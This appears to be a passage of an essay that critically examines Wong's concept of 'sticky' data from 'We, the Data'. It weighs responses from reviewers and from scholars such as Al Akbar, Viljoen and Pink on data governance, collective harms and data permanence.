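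But the refusal is fictional, because Kyi and colleagues wrote the scenario and its ending. They had an outside expert check that the procedure was realistic. As evidence that people can agree about privacy, they cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants settled 97.5 per cent of the scenarios they were given, in just over three minutes on average. Those scenarios concerned smart devices, and agreeing on the settings of a shared speaker is much easier than deciding whether a company may train AI on millions of strangers' photographs.

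Kyi and colleagues admit that assemblies would take time, that companies would try to influence them, and that the group's choice would reduce individual autonomy. They would address the last problem by letting people opt out. In the AI example, though, the platforms ask for an assembly because they cannot trace everyone in the images, and it is hard to honour an opt-out from someone who cannot be traced. Under the 75 per cent rule, there would also be no recommendation if 60 per cent of a panel wanted to refuse, and Kyi and colleagues do not settle whether the company could then go ahead. Even a recommendation to refuse would not help much if the start-up had already trained its model.

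### AI risks beyond personal data

Some harms from AI do not depend on data about people. A model can learn from public code and technical manuals how to break into computer networks, and its developer would have nothing to enter in Wong's registry. The same is true of a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In her July 2026 article, Wong lists changes to work, invented answers and heavy use of water and power among the problems with AI, and limits on personal data would do little about most of them. Even when a chatbot invents something about a person, such as a criminal record, there is no true record to delete.

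Other harms begin with lawfully collected data. Two police forces could use the same software and the same approved photographs, but one might treat a match as a lead to check and the other as grounds for arrest. Only a rule about use would distinguish them, so the AI Act's bans still have a purpose even though they leave the data in place. For the network-hacking model, a government would have to regulate computing power or the model itself, which Wong thinks governments have the most trouble keeping up with.

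## How have reviewers and critics taken up the term?

There seems to be little published criticism of "stickiness" itself. *We, the Data* was shortlisted for the Lionel Gelber Prize, which honours books on international affairs, and its publisher quotes praise from *Science* and the *Journal of Democracy*, but praise for the book doesn't show that people have adopted its vocabulary. Duncan's work on data trusts builds on co-creation, only one of the four properties of sticky data. Wong calls the book agenda-setting, and its first chapter discusses "norm entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until it catches on in a few places and then around the world. Wong's own term is at an early stage by that standard.

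Poon adopts the term without objection. Poon's examples of sticky data are the number of times someone highlights a paragraph in a medical study and how long a pair of shoes sits in an online shopping cart. Poon calls these details sticky because, taken together, they make a person easy to categorise. This reason is closer to linkedness than to permanence, although the review takes its title from "practical immortality", Wong's phrase for the way data last.

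Students who heard Wong speak at the book's launch in 2023 mostly took "sticky" to mean permanent. In reflections published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Diana Zhao explains stickiness as data's "permanence and omnipresence". Sanam Singh calls datafication "eternally sticky, interconnected, and intertwined" with people's lives, which treats interconnection as separate from stickiness, although Wong's meaning includes it. These are first impressions of a talk, but they suggest what the word conveys to someone who has not studied the definition.

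### Trouble with the gum

Chewing gum is a good image for something annoying that won't go away, but it doesn't suit co-creation, because the person who dropped the gum and the person who stepped in it didn't make anything together. Gum is also a single lump that the person who stepped in it can find and scrape off, whereas people rarely know how many copies of their data exist or who has them. The first chapter's image of a "sticky web" that may ensnare people suits linked data better.

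It is also unclear what sticks to what. Al Akbar takes the term to mean that data are hard to separate from the person they came from. The students mean that data stay in storage, and linkedness means that data attach to other data. Data can have one of these properties without another. For example, a dataset may survive for decades after anyone could connect it to a living person, and a false criminal record can become attached to someone within minutes.

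Wong writes that data are "sticky by design" but that regulation can make them "less tacky". That makes sense for storage and linking, but regulation could not make an activity such as a bus ride less mundane, or remove the need for someone to record data about a person.

The metaphor still improves on some of its competitors. Wong complains that people usually hear data compared to oil, dust or exhaust, which makes them either a commodity or a waste product. The image of gum stuck to a shoe at least includes the person the data stick to.

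### Al Akbar's repair

Al Akbar, who teaches politics at Universitas Diponegoro in Indonesia, calls stickiness the most important concept in the book but finds it descriptive. In Al Akbar's view, Wong shows how data attach to people but does not fully explain why the attachment is so strong or why it has such large moral and political consequences. The criticism is mostly fair. Wong does offer a moral premise, that data come from people who hold rights. But cut hair also comes from people who hold rights, so the origin of a thing does not settle how others must treat it.

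To fill the gap, Al Akbar turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that people experience the world through their bodies, not as pure minds separate from them, so their actions and identities are bodily too. Al Akbar infers that data are traces of lived experience. A location history records where a body went, and a sleep tracker records how it rested. Companies that sell such data therefore trade in parts of human experience. Al Akbar concludes that data deserve attention as a human rights matter even when nobody uses them to cause harm, because they extend a living person's existence.

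The argument is weak where it moves from calling data a "trace" of a person to calling it an "extension" of them. A footprint is a trace of a walker but not part of them. Merleau-Ponty's example of an extended body is a blind man's cane, which becomes almost part of the man because he feels the ground through it. Some data may work like this. Poon mentions a friend who wears a Fitbit as a heart monitor and presumably learns something about their own body through it. But Rafaela Aldaco perceived nothing through RentGrow's file on her, and probably did not know it existed until she lost a home because of it.

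Samantha Johnson's case is even harder to explain with this argument. The charges on her background checks belonged to other women, so they did not record anything she had lived through. If data matter because they extend a person's experience, it is difficult to say why these records wronged her.

Al Akbar also draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished the "system" from the "lifeworld". The system is the part of society that runs on administrative and economic logic. In the lifeworld, people form identities, meanings and solidarity by communicating with one another. Habermas thought modern societies go wrong when the system's logic spreads into the lifeworld, a process he called colonisation. Al Akbar sees this happening when friendships become network data, preferences become behavioural profiles and faces become biometric points. States use this data to map security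 risks, companies to steer purchases, and platforms to decide what people see. Citizens who ought to argue and decide things together become objects of information. Al Akbar calls this the colonisation of digital citizenship and suggests it may be a greater threat than the loss of privacy.

This part of the repair works better because it does not require data to be part of anyone. It even fits Johnson, who was rejected by an automated check and found a home by talking to a landlord. But renting a flat was an economic transaction long before anyone automated it, so Al Akbar would have to explain when ordinary administration becomes colonisation. The argument also depends little on stickiness. A platform that sorted citizens by their clicks and deleted the data the same day would still treat those citizens as objects to manage.

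### Are human rights too individual?

Al Akbar also objects to the language of human rights. Al Akbar writes that Wong tends to assume it is an adequate framework, although critics of liberalism have argued that individual rights often fail to capture collective and structural power. Protecting each person's rights over data might still leave citizens without a public sphere where they can take part in democratic life.

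Several of Wong's statements answer this. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the book tries to "resist the tendency for all of us to think we're in this alone". She avoids calling data "yours" or "mine" because "data are also collective", in that companies collect them on millions or billions of people to sort those people into groups and target the groups. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she adds that few data are truly "yours", even those about your innermost feelings. She described losses on "both individual and societal levels" to UBC Okanagan, her university. Poon quotes a passage in which Wong complains that discussion of digital literacy has focused on what individuals can do and neglected communities, governments and companies.

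Wong does address the collective side of data, and Al Akbar partly concedes this by crediting her with an emphasis on community and governance. But a narrower objection remains, because most human rights belong to individuals and it is not obvious who could claim one on behalf of a group that exists only in a company's model.

Wong's answer is more political than legal. She calls human rights "far from a silver bullet" and values them partly as a shared vocabulary around which people can organise. Activists used such vocabularies to establish global norms against torture and landmines. She acknowledges that organising takes time and can have social drawbacks, and that people usually act together when a group is small enough for each member to feel invested. Datafication affects everyone, so somebody has to see enough benefit in organising to take on the burden. This is a sensible account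 of how individual rights can serve a collective cause. But unlike people injured by landmines, people whom an algorithm has sorted into a group usually do not know what has happened to them.

### Adam's tattoo

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) focused on the collective problem two years before Wong's book appeared, so it is not a reply to the book. Viljoen argues that data law attends mostly to "vertical" relations, between a person and the company collecting their data, and largely ignores "horizontal" relations, between people who share some feature that the data reveal.

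Viljoen's main example is based on a real programme. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos to develop tattoo-recognition software. Viljoen imagines a company that sells police a tool for spotting gang tattoos. Prison staff photograph a tattoo on a man called Adam, and police later use the image to detain Ben, who has the same one. In this case, giving Adam a right to refuse would probably protect Ben too, since Adam would be likely to use it.

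Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam regrets his time in a gang. He uploads a photo of his tattoo to a social site for enthusiasts and labels it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the pictures. Nobody has coerced Adam, and he approves of the use, but police still detain Ben. Adam's rights, however strong, don't protect Ben, because Ben's interest depends on what the data imply about him, not on whose data they were.

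Economists might call the effect on Ben an externality, a harm that a transaction does to people outside it. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it misses a difference between pollution and data. A factory owner would gladly eliminate the pollution, while a data company would want to keep the connection between Adam and Ben because it sells that connection. Such connections can extend to millions of people. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who downloaded an app, obtained about 87 million profiles through their social networks, and used them to train a program for targeting political advertisements.

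Stickiness does not explain Ben's case well. The case does not require any record of Ben that could be sticky, and he did not co-create the picture. If the company deleted Adam's photograph after training the software, police could still detain Ben. Wong's remark that data are useful for what collectors can learn from them about "people like us" does cover him, but it does not follow from the four properties.

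Aldaco's landlord, by contrast, judged her by an entry from her own past, not by data about people who resembled her. Viljoen recognizes that risks build up over time, and points out that people who tagged friends in photographs in 2009 could not have known that facial recognition companies would use the images in 2019. But permanence and linkedness explain why one person's old record keeps coming back, while the horizontal relation does not.

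They also differ about what is wrong with datafication. According to *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, datafication threatens people's ability to shape their own lives, but it also creates or worsens unjust relations between groups. If Ben is Black, for example, Viljoen thinks the use of Adam's picture is more serious because it feeds a racialised form of policing. This is a better answer than embodiment to Al Akbar's question about why data matter morally, at least when the harm falls on someone who supplied no data.

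Viljoen's criticism of "dignitarian" reformers also points to a problem in Al Akbar's repair. These reformers treat data as an extension of the self and want to protect them through something like human rights. They often say that society has a stake in data, but their legal remedies still belong to individuals. If the tattoo picture is an extension of Adam, then Adam should decide what happens to it, and Ben gets no say. Wong comes close to this view when she asks readers to imagine data "not as part of the market, but as part of us". Her proposed registry avoids the difficulty, because a regulator could reject the company's purpose regardless of what Adam wanted. Viljoen likewise wants democratic institutions to weigh the interests of everyone affected.

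Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, wrote that it had already changed Waldman's understanding of privacy. Waldman calls people who use tracking technologies "unwitting accomplices" because companies use their behaviour to influence everyone else. Wong calls the same people "co-creators", a more flattering term that implies a claim on the data rather than some responsibility for how the data affect others. Adam seems to be both a co-creator and an accomplice.

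Much of the reasoning behind stickiness predates Wong's use of the word. Viljoen had already argued that one person's data are nearly worthless alone, that their value lies in what they reveal about groups, and that property rights would not solve the problem. Wong mainly adds an emphasis on how long data last and the argument that nobody can fully own something two parties made. The term also makes these ideas more accessible to people who don't read law reviews.

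### Data that break

In *Broken data*, Pink, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2018) describe data as things that decay, develop gaps and need repair, a very different metaphor from stickiness. The paper came out five years before Wong's book, so it was not a response, but its evidence challenges the idea that data last by themselves.

One study by Pink and colleagues followed 18 people in Australia and Sweden who tracked their own activity. A participant called David kept his wristband working for about a week by poking it, and was still wearing it three days after it stopped. Pink's own records had gaps from when she forgot to charge her device or travelled without mobile data, and her two apps gave different readings. Pink and colleagues cite a 2013 market survey in which more than half of the Americans who had owned a modern activity tracker no longer used it.

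Another study examined 15 years of messages from Suomi24, a Finnish online forum. The researchers found a gap in the data from 2004 and 2005 that nobody at the company could explain. A spam bot caused a surge in July 2009 that at first looked like a reaction to a dramatic event. Members of the project spent two years cleaning and repairing the data before they could use them as they wanted.

These findings suggest that digital data are not naturally permanent, since somebody has to pay for servers, fix errors and remember what the files contain. Yet the same forum data sat on company servers for over a decade until the owner opened them to researchers, who used the old conversations in a way their writers probably didn't expect. That supports Wong's point that people cannot know where data will go. The two metaphors are compatible if data last when somebody has a reason to maintain them.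 A tenant-screening company has such a reason, whereas only David had a reason to maintain the data from his wristband.

Broken data can also be sticky, and this may be worse for the person than a complete record. David found that his wristband didn't register cycling, so he put it in his jeans pocket, where it would count his pedalling as steps. He stopped logging his swims because he got no reward for them in the app. He told Pink that he felt no responsibility to give the company accurate data. David was co-creating his data more actively than Wong describes, because he deliberately shaped the record as well as supplying the activity. This gave him a little power over the company, but an insurer who bought his data ten years later would conclude from it that he never swam.
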